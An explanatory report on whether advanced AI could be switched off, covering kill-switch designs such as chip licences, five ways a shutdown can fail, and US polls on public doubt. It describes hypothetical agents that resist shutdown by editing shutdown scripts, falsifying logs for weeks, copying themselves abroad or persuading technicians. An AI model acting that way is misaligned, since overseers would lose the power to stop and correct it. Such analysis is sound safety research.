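# Public Doubts About Whether Advanced AI Could Be Shut Down

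## What is an AI kill switch, and how could one fail?

An AI kill switch, or off switch, is any means by which people can stop an AI system from running or acting, whether or not the system cooperates. Examples include unplugging a power cable, cancelling a password, and using a chip that stops computing when its permission runs out. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable models at a given time, has no single kill switch, though companies and researchers have built or designed many partial ones. Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?* reports that in September 2026 a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic floated making kill switches mandatory. A bill to require something similar was already before the US Congress. Some people, however, doubt that anyone could switch off a sufficiently advanced system.

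Much of the worry is about AI agents, systems that take a series of actions, such as running programs or using websites, with little human direction. Unlike a chatbot that only answers questions, an agent can start programs that keep running after it stops. Specialists call it loss of control when people can no longer direct or stop such a system.

### The button on the factory floor

The everyday picture of an off switch comes from industry. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), the international standard for emergency stops, requires that a single human action trigger the stop, and that the stop work at all times and override the machine's other functions. According to the American standards body ANSI, the device may be a palm button, a rope, a bar or a foot pedal. A European Commission document gives the colours as red on yellow and adds that the stop should end the danger as quickly as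 possible without creating further risks.

These rules rely on several assumptions that are true of a metal press. There is only one machine, it stays in one place, the worker beside it can see when something goes wrong, and it does not interfere when someone reaches for the button.

A trained AI model is a very large file of numbers, and the company that offers it loads copies onto many servers. As a result, there is no single plug to pull, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. Mark Nitzberg, who directs a centre for AI safety research at Berkeley, said that a factory has one big switch, but that for AI the idea is "a little bit more of an aspiration than a reality."

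The comparison still holds where one company controls all the servers, because stopping a model can then be as simple as cutting their power or network connection. Thierry Poibeau of the French research centre CNRS made a similar distinction in RTL Today's *Debate over potential dangers* (2026). He said that nobody controls AI as a whole, but an operator can shut down a particular system if it controls the machines and services that system depends on.

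An AI kill switch is more like a refinery's safety system than a red button. *AI Kill Switches*, a briefing by Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, points to the systems that halt a refinery or chemical plant when conditions become hazardous. Those systems depend on instruments to detect the danger, and an AI switch would too, because an agent misusing a password produces no noise or smoke to alert people. The red button has limits even in factories, and the ISO standard excludes machines on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk.

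### Where people can intervene

Researchers who write about stopping AI usually divide the controls into layers. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a polling report, distinguishes three: power, network and physical access to data centres; the deployed model; and the specialised chips. Feldgoise and colleagues divide the controls more finely and stress that each control has an owner, who may be neither the developer nor the owner of the AI system. Most layers allow both small and large interventions, such as disconnecting one chip or a whole data centre.

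The physical layer is the bluntest. An operator inside the building can turn off the machines, but cutting the power from outside is much less certain to work because data centres keep backup power on site. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a white paper from Brown University (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), cites two recent events in which backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. Cutting network connections from outside means reaching many private firms, and missing one path can be enough to defeat the effort. The white paper arranges the possible responses in six steps, with grid disconnection last because it is the least precise and the most expensive. Its scope note says that running a finished model takes far less computing power than training it. This matters for every layer, because the places that could host a runaway system are smaller, more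 numerous and harder to spot than the places that could have produced it.

A developer has finer control over a model it has deployed. It can halt the model altogether, shut out one customer, or withdraw the credentials (passwords, keys and access tokens) that an agent needs to act. Salesforce's MuleSoft sells Agent Kill Switch, which lets an operator halt a single request, one session, one agent or an entire company account, Axios reported. The claim that it works even against an evasive agent comes from Salesforce itself. These controls are generally limited because a company can withdraw only the credentials it knows about and halt only the copies of the model it runs. Colgan and colleagues expect both limits to cause trouble, because an agent may hold accounts that no human has on record and copies of the model may already be running elsewhere.

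Controls in the chips reverse the usual logic by stopping the machine unless an authority keeps sending a signal to carry on. In the version Nitzberg described to Hall, a keep-alive message must reach every data-centre chip each minute. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), proposed a slower variant called an operating licence, a key that the manufacturer or a regulator renews periodically and without which the chip will not work.

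The reason for the reversal is practical. As Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, argues, nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that sits in an unknown place, shielded and disconnected from the internet. Petrie's design scatters thousands of small security circuits across each chip. Every circuit works as follows:

1. It generates a random number for one-time use and sends it to the authoriser.
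2. The authoriser signs a licence that is valid for that number alone.
3. The circuit checks the signature and, if it is genuine, tops up a stored allowance.
4. The allowance falls by one with each operation. At zero, the circuit blocks the small but essential piece of the chip's work that it controls.

An attacker can't reuse an old licence, because the next request carries a new number. Breaking the circuits is also difficult, because an attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging the working logic next to them. Petrie calculates that 10,000 circuits would take up less than 1% of an Nvidia H100, a common AI chip.

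Petrie suggests making licences valid for several days, so that a network fault does not halt legitimate users. But a chip with a fresh licence could then keep computing for days after the authoriser had decided to stop it. A one-minute signal removes that delay but shuts the chip down whenever the connection is lost.

Chip controls of this kind remain designs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rated 20 hardware-level controls for feasibility. It classed a cloud company's power to cut off a customer as deployable now, but off-switches embedded in chips as still needing research and development. CNAS estimated that hardening its proposal would take 18 months to four years. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) also lists protection against tampering by well-funded attackers as an open challenge.

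NVIDIA, the largest maker of AI chips, opposes building kill switches into them. *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that a built-in switch would help hackers and create a single point of failure. Petrie's scattered circuits partly address this objection on the chip itself, but less so where the authoriser keeps the signing keys. Petrie accepts that a thief with the keys could bypass the scheme, and that destroying every copy of them would permanently disable the chips. To reduce these risks, Petrie proposes keeping backups in several places and requiring independent parties to cooperate to use the keys.

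### Five ways a shutdown can fail

The doubts about all these controls fall into five groups. The groups are only a convenient way to keep the arguments separate, and a real failure would often fit more than one.

| Way of failing | What goes wrong | A concrete case |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | The system runs in places the switch does not cover | A company shuts down its servers while a copy of the model keeps running on a stranger's machine abroad |
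| Timing | Nobody notices soon enough | An agent copies a customer database at two in the morning, and the staff read the alert at nine |
| Resistance | The system acts against the shutdown | An agent with orders to finish a task edits the script that would have turned it off |
| Will | The people in charge do not use the switch | A manager who stands to lose a large contract waits another day for better evidence |
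| Cost | Stopping the system does serious harm itself | A hospital loses its appointment system, which depended on the same servers |

Of the five failures in the table, only resistance requires a system that works against its operators, since the other four can prevent the shutdown of a passive program. Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, a computer scientist at Sorbonne University, complained to RTL Today that talk of kill switches feeds the misleading idea that the greatest danger is an AI with a will of its own. He sees growing dependence on these systems as the more concrete risk. In the table's terms, he thinks people worry too much about resistance and too little about cost.

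Colgan and colleagues argue that the rows can overlap, because a capable system could cause the other failures itself. It could feed its operators false monitoring data so that nobody notices, or persuade, deceive or coerce the people who would otherwise order the shutdown. To an outside observer, it would look as if people had acted too late or lacked the will to act.

### One agent in two settings

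Suppose a company runs an agent that looks for security holes in its clients' networks, and the agent starts breaking into strangers' networks. The agent runs on the company's own servers, in one building.

As long as the agent has not copied itself elsewhere, the company can reach it and end the program, cancel its passwords or pull out the cable. Hussein Abbass of the University of New South Wales, cited by RTL Today, considers an emergency stop for a centralised system like this "theoretically and practically possible."

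Stopping an AI in time is harder. OpenAI's procedure, as Axios described it, has an AI monitor alert staff when an agent appears to be doing something dangerous. The staff must then pause the agent unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. That is a quick response for a person woken at night, but a program can do a lot in half an hour. An agent that resisted could make the delay far longer. In a scenario that Colgan and colleagues constructed, an agent gives its operators falsified logs for weeks. Once a technician is about to pull the cable, though, the agent can do little except try to talk them out of it.

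The company can tolerate this shutdown because it can stop the one agent and leave its other services running, but it may still be unwilling to act. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the RAND Corporation, told Hall that companies lack the incentive to use a switch, even where one is trivial to build, because a shutdown hurts their operations and competitive position. A firm that has not decided in advance who may order a shutdown, and on what evidence, will have to decide while the break-ins are happening.

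Now suppose the same agent runs on an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are public, so anyone can run a copy. Copies are running on rented cloud servers, at a university, in a small private data centre and on a few powerful home computers, spread across four countries.

The developer can withdraw the model from its own website, but this doesn't affect copies that other people have downloaded. A cloud company can close the rented account, but Ansari notes that customers can move to a provider in a less regulated country and that closing accounts has no effect on privately owned machines. Chip licences might one day cover private data centres, but they would probably miss home computers because CNAS would apply them mainly to data-centre chips.

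Once an AI agent has copied itself, the time it takes to shut it down depends on when someone finds the last copy, not the first. Colgan and colleagues concede that pulling the plug is unlikely to work if an agent can set itself up on new machines faster than anyone can detect it and order a shutdown. A single undiscovered copy is enough for the shutdown to fail, even if none of the copies resists.

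Finding the will to use a kill switch requires four governments and a larger number of operators to agree, and any one of them can refuse or hesitate. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, find it unclear even for the American proposals who would activate the switch, what it would shut off and when its use would be justified. Ansari also expects many states to reject remote control over their chips because of the leverage it would give to whoever held it.

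Broader shutdown measures also cause more disruption, because cutting off a data centre or part of the network stops everything else that runs there. Nicolas Papernot, a computer security specialist at the University of Toronto, told RTL Today that using computing power as a kill switch will get harder as institutions come to rely on AI, since their legitimate work would stop along with the rogue program.

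Feldgoise and colleagues write that anyone ordering a shutdown needs to know where the incident comes from, which measure would end it with the least disruption, who controls that measure, and how to check that it worked. The company in the first case has most of this information in-house. In the second case, there may be nobody who fully knows where the incident comes from. Specialists disagree about how much of that gap better preparation could close, but there is little dispute that the two cases differ. Vermeer called a local cutoff "probably technically trivial" and a global one almost impossible.

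### Wanting a switch and trusting one

Polls can measure whether people want a kill switch and, separately, whether they expect it to work. Whether it would actually work depends on machines, companies and laws, so no poll can settle that question.

In public debate, people easily confuse demand for an off switch with confidence that one would work. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute asked 1,007 likely US voters whether the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch; 86% agreed and 6% disagreed. The result is good evidence that voters want a switch, but not that they think it would work, because the institute specified no mechanism and did not ask whether one would succeed. A voter who assumes engineers can build such a switch would agree with the statement, and so would one who fears they can't and wants companies to hold back until they can.

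In the opinion piece *Mandatory kill switch for AI*, Wallis (2026) borrows a rule from electricians that people have to see an off switch work before they trust it. Factory workers can watch someone press the red button and see the machine stop. Most people have never watched anyone shut down a frontier model, so when a pollster asks whether humans could do it, they have to imagine what a shutdown would involve. Respondents who imagine a model on one company's servers may give the opposite answer from those who imagine copies in four countries, and both may be right about the case they have in mind.

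## How many people doubt that advanced AI could be switched off?

Pollsters do not appear to have asked a representative sample directly whether shutting down advanced AI would work. The closest substitute is an October 2025 poll in which 63% of American adults thought it likely that AI would one day slip out of human control. Only 25% called it very likely, and the question was about control in general rather than shutdown. Polls from 2026 found larger majorities, some above 80%, but they measured worry about AI or support for safeguards, which are less relevant to whether people think a shutdown would work.

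### The 63% who expect humans to lose control

Yahoo/YouGov (2025) surveyed 1,770 US adults from 23 to 27 October 2025, with a margin of error of 3.1 percentage points. The survey asked how likely each of five predictions about AI was to come true "at some point in the future." The most relevant prediction was that AI would become "so intellectually advanced that humans won't be able to control it anymore."

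| Prediction (shortened) | Very likely | Somewhat likely | Total likely | Total unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI keeps improving but never surpasses human intelligence | 22% | 39% | 61% | 39% |
| AI can perform any intellectual task a human can | 22% | 42% | 64% | 36% |
| AI helps to solve problems like cancer and climate change | 15% | 45% | 60% | 40% |
| AI becomes too advanced for humans to control | 25% | 38% | 63% | 37% |
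| AI destroys humanity | 20% | 34% | 53% | 47% |

(Some totals are a point off because of rounding.)

The doubt was widespread but mostly mild. More people said the loss of control was "somewhat likely" than "very likely", though only 10% of the sample said it was not likely at all. This question had no "not sure" option, but the one just before it, on AI's overall effect on humanity, did, and 13% chose it. Some of the 63% therefore probably had no settled opinion.

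The figure could overstate how many people doubt that advanced AI could be switched off. Some respondents may have taken "control" to mean only directing an AI, not stopping it. They may expect AI to stop following human direction but still think engineers could shut it down.

It could also be too low, because the prediction combines the claim that AI will become extremely advanced with the claim that humans will then be unable to control it. A person might be sure that nobody could switch off a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks, but think nobody will ever build one. That person should answer "unlikely." So should someone whose doubts about shutdown have nothing to do with the AI's intellect, such as a person who expects companies to hesitate to switch it off, or who worries about copies running on strangers' machines.

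### Uncontrollable, but never smarter than humans?

In the same poll, 61% thought it likely that AI "will continue to improve, but it will never surpass human intelligence." This seems to clash with the 63% who expected humans to lose control of it. The two shares add up to 124%, so at least 24% of respondents must have called both predictions likely, and as many as 61% could have.

The two beliefs are compatible because an AI system doesn't have to be smarter than people to escape their control. Computer worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine, have no real intelligence, yet some have been very hard to get rid of. An AI agent with only an ordinary hacker's skills could likewise defeat a shutdown by spreading widely or timing its actions well.

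It is doubtful, though, that a quarter or more of the respondents reasoned this way. A simpler explanation is that many of them used "likely" loosely, and two answers from the same survey support it. While 53% thought it likely that AI would destroy humanity, only 47% expected AI to have a mostly negative effect on humanity. So at least 6% called destruction likely without expecting a mostly negative effect. Those answers are hard to reconcile unless "somewhat likely" meant closer to "it could happen." Someone who used the phrase that way could say, without contradiction, that AI might escape human control and that it might stall below the human level.

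The format probably added to the confusion. Majorities called all five predictions likely, both hopeful and grim, and four of the five totals fell between 60% and 64%. When people rate a list of statements quickly, some give every statement the same mildly positive answer. The statement about human intelligence also combines two claims, and a respondent focused on the first, that AI will continue to improve, could easily have agreed without thinking much about the second.

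For these reasons, the 25% who answered "very likely" are a safer estimate of how many Americans firmly expected a loss of control. The 63% also includes many people who may only have thought it possible.

### Fear of AI in September 2026

Several pollsters asked about AI as a danger to human life in September 2026, a month of public warnings about rogue AI agents. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Quinnipiac University Poll survey of US adults released on 30 September, found that 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Another 25% had little or no concern.

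The words "could potentially" cover even small risks. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a hundred has good reason to be concerned, but may still expect an off switch to work in nearly all cases. The threat could also come from a system that people are able to stop. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so. A terrorist group using an AI model to design a weapon, for example, might be able to switch the model off but would not want to.

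The 33% doesn't measure how many people doubt that AI could be shut down either. Quinnipiac asked only which of two things worried people more, so someone who was very afraid of autonomous agents but slightly more afraid of human criminals would be counted in the 52%.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published on 18 September 2026, came closer to the idea of losing control. Most Americans in that poll worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and wanted companies to slow AI development but not stop it. Someone with that worry may think that people could shut such a model down quickly or that they would have no chance.

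Headlines about a Politico poll published in the same week described its result in increasingly strong terms. Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that about two-thirds of respondents saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026), apparently about the same poll, described this as fear. Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) followed two days later. People who call a risk moderate are estimating it, and may or may not be frightened. This 63% is unrelated to the 63% in the Yahoo/YouGov poll, which asked a different question a year earlier.

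### What the 86% measures

The largest majorities come from questions about what people want. In October 2026, about 8 in 10 US adults told AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, that it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control. Associated Press' *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reported that about as many wanted the government to prioritise protecting workers. AP-NORC asked respondents how important it was to ensure human control, but not whether the government could do so.

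The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) reports that 86% of likely voters in June 2026 agreed that "There should be a guaranteed 'off switch' for the most powerful AI systems." Another 9% were not sure, and the margin of error was 4.2 points. This result, too, measures whether people want an off switch, not whether they think one can be built.

Support for an off switch differs little between the groups that worry most about AI and those that worry less, which suggests that the 86% does not reflect doubt or fear. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), which reports a poll for *The Economist* from 18 to 21 September, found that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. The AI Policy Institute found much closer levels of support for an off switch in the two parties, at 88% and 83%.

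These two polls were separate and taken three months apart, but the institute's own figures for age show the same pattern. Among voters aged 65 and over, 73% were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 41% of those aged 18 to 34. Yet 74% of that youngest group wanted a guaranteed off switch. Evidently, many people want one without being especially worried about AI.

Agree/disagree questions tend to produce high levels of agreement because some respondents agree with almost any reasonable-sounding statement, a habit survey researchers call acquiescence. Researchers usually address this by making people choose between two opposing positions. The institute did this for most of its policy questions, pairing each option with its strongest objection, but not for the off switch. Respondents read no objections to a switch, such as NVIDIA's argument that building one in would help hackers.

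In the same survey, support for banning local data centres depended on the alternative offered. 57% of voters preferred a ban to data centres with no AI-specific rules, but only 38% preferred an identically worded ban to data centres with safety requirements. Asking voters to choose between a mandatory switch and, for example, voluntary shutdown plans would be a much harder test of the 86% figure.

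The order of the questions may also have increased support for an off switch. Earlier items had mentioned cyberattacks, bioweapons and nuclear attacks, and two statements about control came immediately before the one about the switch. 82% agreed with the second of these, that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it. Respondents who had just agreed with that would find it odd to reject an off switch.

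The first statement in the series drew 84% agreement. It combined the claim that "there is a serious risk of losing control of these systems" with a call for Congress to deal with that risk. Respondents could give only one answer to both parts, so the result does not show that 84% of voters believe the risk is serious. Someone who thought the risk was small but saw no harm in Congress looking into it might well have agreed.

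Groups with a stake in AI policy pay for many of these polls, including the Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 US adults. Even an honest sponsor can shape the results by choosing what to ask and what to put in the headline. The AI Policy Institute polls to inform policymakers, and it put the 86% figure on the cover of its report, *The AI Safety Majority*.

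Polls from different sponsors can make the public look more or less worried about AI. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans want to feel in control of AI*, 42% of voters expected AI to be more helpful in future and 39% expected it to be more harmful. The AI Policy Institute found that 56% of likely voters were more concerned than excited, while only 18% were more excited than concerned. The two organisations asked different questions, so it is impossible to tell from these results how much of the difference comes from sponsorship.

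Sponsorship and wording probably don't explain most of the 86%, because a university poll that mentioned a drawback found equally strong support for a related measure. In that Quinnipiac poll, 86% favoured requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9% were opposed. A more balanced question about an off switch might lower the figure, but is unlikely to eliminate the majority.

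The AI Policy Institute also gave less weight to respondents who failed attention checks, and it published the wording of its questions. In 2023 it had paid YouGov to repeat a set of its questions, and the results matched closely. This is good evidence that the institute's panel of respondents is sound, but it doesn't show whether the wording skewed the answers, because YouGov used the same wording.

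In the survey, the institute asked voters to choose between a temporary ban on more powerful AI and mandatory guardrails, which would include measures to prevent AI from evading human control. They preferred the guardrails by 66% to 21%. Anyone convinced that such measures would fail would have had good reason to choose the ban, so the result suggests that most voters don't consider controlling AI hopeless. This is weak evidence, since people may dislike bans for many other reasons.

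### The 69% in a reader survey

The highest figure for outright doubt comes from a survey of readers of *The Epoch Times*, an American newspaper. *Epoch Survey Reveals Growing Concerns About Artificial Intelligence* (Pointer, 2026) reports that 69% of them disagreed that humans will be able to maintain control over increasingly advanced AI systems. About 11% thought humans will, and 20% were unsure or neutral. The newspaper collected 1,063 responses by email and social media on 6 and 7 May 2026.

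The number of responses is slightly larger than in the AI Policy Institute's poll, but a larger sample does not correct for bias in who responds. These respondents were readers of one newspaper who saw an invitation to a survey about AI and chose to answer it. People with strong feelings about a subject are more likely to do so.

A made-up example shows how far this can distort a result. Suppose that 30 of every 100 readers doubt that humans will keep control, but that doubters are five times as likely to respond. Doubters will then send 150 replies for every 70 from other readers, or 68% of the total. Collecting ten times as many replies in the same way would produce the same 68%. Nobody knows whether *Epoch Times* readers behaved like this, and there is no way to correct the figure without knowing who didn't respond.

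The AI Policy Institute's respondents were also volunteers, but they had joined panels that supply people for surveys in general, so an interest in AI is less likely to have brought them in. The institute weighted their answers by gender, race, education, age and 2024 vote to match the voting population. Such weighting can't remove every bias, since two people of the same age, education and party may differ in how much they care about technology. Still, it provides grounds for treating the result as representative of voters, which the newspaper's survey lacks.

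The newspaper's question was better in one respect. Its readers had to reject an optimistic statement to express doubt, so a habit of agreeing would have lowered the 69%, and they could give a neutral answer if they had no view. Most of the other statements were pessimistic, and agreement with them was often even higher; for example, 88% agreed that AI development is advancing faster than our ability to control it. If a pollster put the question that produced the 69% to a representative sample, the result would be more useful than most of the figures in this section. A question about a particular shutdown, specifying the kind of system and who controls the switch, would be better still.

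### Has the doubt grown?

It is hard to say how many people doubt that advanced AI could be switched off, because long-run, comparable opinion data on AI is rare, as the research publication Our World in Data notes. Pollsters have followed general attitudes to AI for several years, but the October 2025 question about control does not seem to be part of a published series.

The longest useful record of the general mood about AI comes from Pew Research Center (2026), an American polling organisation. Pew asks whether people are more excited than concerned about the growing use of AI in daily life, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The share who were more concerned was 37% in November 2021, when the question was worded somewhat differently, and 38% in December 2022. It jumped to 52% by August 2023, as millions of people tried a capable chatbot for the first time following OpenAI's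 release of ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. The share has barely moved since and was 52% again in June 2026, even though far more powerful systems came out in between.

Other poll series have changed more recently, though not all in the same direction. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported that 55% of Americans in a March 2026 Quinnipiac poll expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points from April 2025. The share was 53% in Quinnipiac's September poll, so it had not risen after the warnings about rogue agents.

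*Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* (Lange, 2026) reported that 39% of respondents in the Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September thought AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% a month earlier. According to Gallup (2026), attitudes improved for two years before cooling in 2026, especially among young adults. The Foundation for American Innovation, by contrast, found that the share of people who say AI worries them has fallen over three years to around four in ten.

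The changes among young people also make it harder to say which age group is more doubtful. Older voters were much more concerned than younger ones in the AI Policy Institute's June poll, but in AP-NORC's October poll, adults under 30 expressed more concern than those over 60. The pollsters asked different questions, of likely voters in one case and all adults in the other, and neither result is about whether a shutdown would work.

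These trends can't be used to update the 63% figure, which Yahoo/YouGov collected almost a year before the warnings of September 2026 and the public argument over mandatory kill switches. Both could have made people more doubtful by giving them examples of AI systems out of control, or reassured some people that companies and lawmakers were working on a way to stop such systems. Only asking the same question again would show which effect was stronger.

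All of these polls are American, and their results may not hold in other countries. Most countries have no company that builds frontier AI, so people abroad would usually control whether a system is switched off. A respondent in Norway, for example, would have to judge whether an American or Chinese company could stop its system and whether it would do so for Norway's sake.

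## What reasons do people give for doubting a switch, or for trusting one?

People who doubt that anyone could stop advanced AI often blame other people, such as lawmakers who act too slowly or companies and countries that are racing each other. Those who trust an off switch more often talk about the machine itself, pointing out that somebody built it and that it needs electricity. The two sides are therefore often arguing about different things.

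Most of these reasons come from answers to broader questions about AI. The quotations that researchers and journalists choose to publish show what some people think, but not how many think it.

### How often people bring up control themselves

In a Yahoo/YouGov poll, 63% of Americans said humans would probably lose control of AI, but they were responding to a prediction the pollster had written. Far fewer raise the subject on their own. In *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025), 57% of 5,023 US adults rated AI's risks for society as high or very high. When that group explained why in their own words, 17% mentioned people's ability to control AI, 27% mentioned the erosion of human skills and relationships, and 18% mentioned damage to accurate information.

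About one adult in ten both rated the risks high and gave control as a reason. The share who worry about control is probably larger, because only people with strong ratings were asked for a reason, and they were asked only for their main one. But the category also includes people who were thinking of weak regulation and had no view on whether a shutdown would work.

Other surveys also suggest that more practical worries come first. When asked which worried them more, voters leaned towards economic disruption over AI escaping human control, according to a pollster writing for the Foundation for American Innovation. In December 2025, Anthropic had its model Claude interview 80,508 Claude users around the world. The resulting report, *What 81,000 people want from AI*, lists unreliable answers as the most common concern (26.7%), followed by jobs and the economy (22.3%) and loss of human autonomy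 (21.9%). The autonomy category included both AI making decisions without oversight and people becoming passive. The participants had chosen to use Claude and to be interviewed by it, so they don't represent any country's population.

Some people who complain about a lack of control over AI may still believe it could be shut down, since the complaint makes most sense if they think more control would help. Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025) found that two-thirds of Americans did not trust AI to be safe, and one of the main reasons they gave was that it lacked sufficient control and regulation.

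### Too slow, or already too late

A man in his sixties told Kennedy and colleagues that "Society will be too slow to regulate and control AI." He expected the technology to advance faster than people could foresee its effects, which would make it extremely difficult to put safety plans and laws in place. This is a doubt about timing, but the delay he had in mind is years of slow lawmaking. Passing laws faster would not solve the separate problem of night-shift staff reading an alert too late.

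Others think it is already too late to stop AI. Live Science's *'There's no shoving that genie back in the bottle'* reports on a 2025 reader poll about whether to let AI surpass human intelligence. Of the 1,787 readers who responded, 46% wanted to stop development immediately and 30% wanted to delay it until proper safeguards existed. Only 9% thought the benefits would outweigh the risks. But most who left comments thought it was too late even to consider a delay.

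The readers chose to take part, so the percentages apply only to them. The same person could easily have voted to stop AI and commented that "it is too late", because the vote expresses a wish and the comment is a forecast.

One commenter explained the pessimism: "It's an international arms race and the knowledge is out there." A country in a race has a reason not to stop first, and even a country willing to stop could not recall knowledge that has spread around the world.

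Both are good reasons to doubt that anyone could halt AI development everywhere, but much weaker reasons to doubt that a company could switch off a particular system in its own building. Even a worldwide halt to development would leave every existing model running until somebody turned it off. Someone who says it is too late to stop AI may therefore have no opinion on whether one system could be shut down.

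The same commenter had another worry about reach, that millions or billions of AI agents could crowd humans out even if none of them surpassed human intelligence.

### Smarter than us, or too useful to lose

People who worry that an AI might resist being shut down usually point to its intelligence. They expect an AI smarter than humans to see the shutdown coming. "Humanity has never dealt with something smarter than itself," a software engineer in South Korea told Anthropic's interviewer. The engineer concluded only that people should think about how to prepare.

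Eileen Yam, one of Kennedy's co-authors at the Pew Research Center, said on the podcast of the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours that a notable share of people's written answers mentioned *Terminator* or *2001: A Space Odyssey*. In both films a machine fights the people trying to stop it. The films may not have caused these beliefs, since people also use well-known stories to explain fears they already have.

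Hardly anyone in these surveys and comments says a shutdown would fail because of what people would lose. This is surprising, because so many people worry that we will come to depend on AI. In the survey by Kennedy and colleagues, 51% were extremely or very concerned that people would get worse at doing things on their own. One teacher wanted adults who remember a world without AI to pass their skills on to children. A lawyer in Israel who uses AI to review contracts told Anthropic's interviewer that they feared losing the ability to read unaided.

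These people were talking about education and character, but their worry also applies to shutdown. A law firm whose staff can still review contracts by hand would lose some time if its AI system went down. If the staff had forgotten how, the firm would have to stop work, so its managers would have a strong reason to keep a faulty system running.

### Distrust of the people holding the switch

A working switch is useless if its owner won't press it. In a poll of 2,064 US adults in May 2026, CBS News (2026) found that two-thirds thought government policy would probably or certainly fail to ensure appropriate use of AI. Majorities of every age group and education level agreed. Asked why companies encourage people to use AI, large majorities said it was to give the companies more power and to replace human workers.

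Young Americans expressed a similar suspicion in focus groups that the Foundation for American Innovation's pollster ran for *The New York Times*. They worried that AI was shifting power from workers like them to companies and employers. Someone who thinks a company wants AI for power will not expect it to give up that power at the first sign of trouble.

However, CBS News asked about appropriate use, not emergencies. A government that is bad at policing everyday misuse might still act quickly if an AI agent were visibly attacking a hospital. Most Democrats and independents doubted the government, while Republicans, whose party held the presidency, were divided. Some of the distrust may therefore be directed at the current administration and could change after an election.

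Distrust can also make people oppose a switch that they think would work. A government able to turn off any AI system could turn off one that its critics relied on, and a company could use a safety shutdown as an excuse to cut off a competitor. None of these polls separates people who fear that the owner would use the switch too readily from people who expect the owner to do nothing.

In a survey by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that wants stricter limits on advanced AI, one in five adults said they trusted nobody for guidance on AI safety. Half expected companies to develop expert-level AI with minimal safeguards. Expert-level AI means systems as good as skilled professionals at a wide range of tasks.

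But when the institute asked who should decide whether and how to develop advanced AI, national regulators were among the top choices, along with international and independent scientific organisations. Technology companies came fourth. People can doubt that a regulator will do its job well and still prefer it to the companies.

### Do people who know more about AI doubt more?

The Future of Life Institute's autumn 2025 survey also included a quiz on whether AI could already do various things, would be able to within some number of years, or never would. Many respondents knew that AI can already recommend films and translate accurately, and that it could not run a successful company. Just under half knew that AI can already deceive people, and fewer knew that it can act to prevent its own shutdown.

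The pollsters then grouped respondents by how many of 16 answers they got right. The high group (24% of respondents) got at least 12, the moderate group (61%) got 8 to 11, and the low group (15%) got 7 or fewer. Respondents also rated possible reasons for and against building advanced AI. The survey's term for superintelligence is "superhuman AI".

| Share who called this a good reason | High scorers | Moderate | Low scorers |
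|---|---|---|---|
| Against superhuman AI: it becomes impossible to control | 77% | 66% | 52% |
| Against superhuman AI: potential human extinction | 79% | 65% | 48% |
| For superhuman AI: solving all major scientific challenges | 69% | 67% | 59% |
| For superhuman AI: ending disease, ageing and death | 55% | 60% | 55% |
| For expert-level AI: curing diseases | 91% | 83% | 68% |

For the first row, respondents judged how good a reason loss of control would be, not how likely it was. Their answers therefore don't show that learning what AI can do makes people doubt that anyone could control it.

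The groups also differed in age and education. Of the high scorers, 47% were 55 or older and 53% had a college education. Of the low scorers, 36% were under 35 and 78% had no college degree. Older voters were much more concerned about AI in the AI Policy Institute's poll, so age could explain part of the gap. A fairer test would compare high and low scorers of the same age and education.

People may also learn about AI because they already worry about it. Among the high scorers, 59% often thought about AI's long-term effects. Someone who already fears losing control of AI is more likely to read an article about a model that avoided shutdown, and so to answer a pollster's question about it correctly.

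The quiz could have produced some of the gap, because believing that AI can resist shutdown earned a point. Two people might each get ten of the other answers right. One assumes that AI is capable of anything sinister, says it can already deceive people and avoid being switched off, and scores 12, which is in the high group. The other says AI will never do either and scores 10, which is in the moderate group. They may know equally little about AI research, but the more suspicious one would be classed among the best informed. Blanket suspicion would lose points on other questions, such as whether AI could run a company, which limits this effect.

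"Not sure" answers would also widen the 25-point gap on control, because a respondent who chose that option throughout would fail the quiz and would not count as calling loss of control a good reason. This may be why low scorers were also 23 points less likely to be impressed by the case for curing diseases. But they were only 10 points less likely to value superhuman AI's help with scientific challenges, and equally likely to value an end to disease and ageing, so indecision probably doesn't explain the whole gap on control.

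But people who rated their own knowledge of AI as advanced or expert, used AI often, or worked in technology held views closer to those of low scorers on the quiz. Among self-rated experts, 46% supported unrestricted development, as did 52% of people working in AI or machine learning, compared with 39% of low scorers. These groups may overrate their knowledge, have jobs that depend on AI, or know things the quiz didn't cover.

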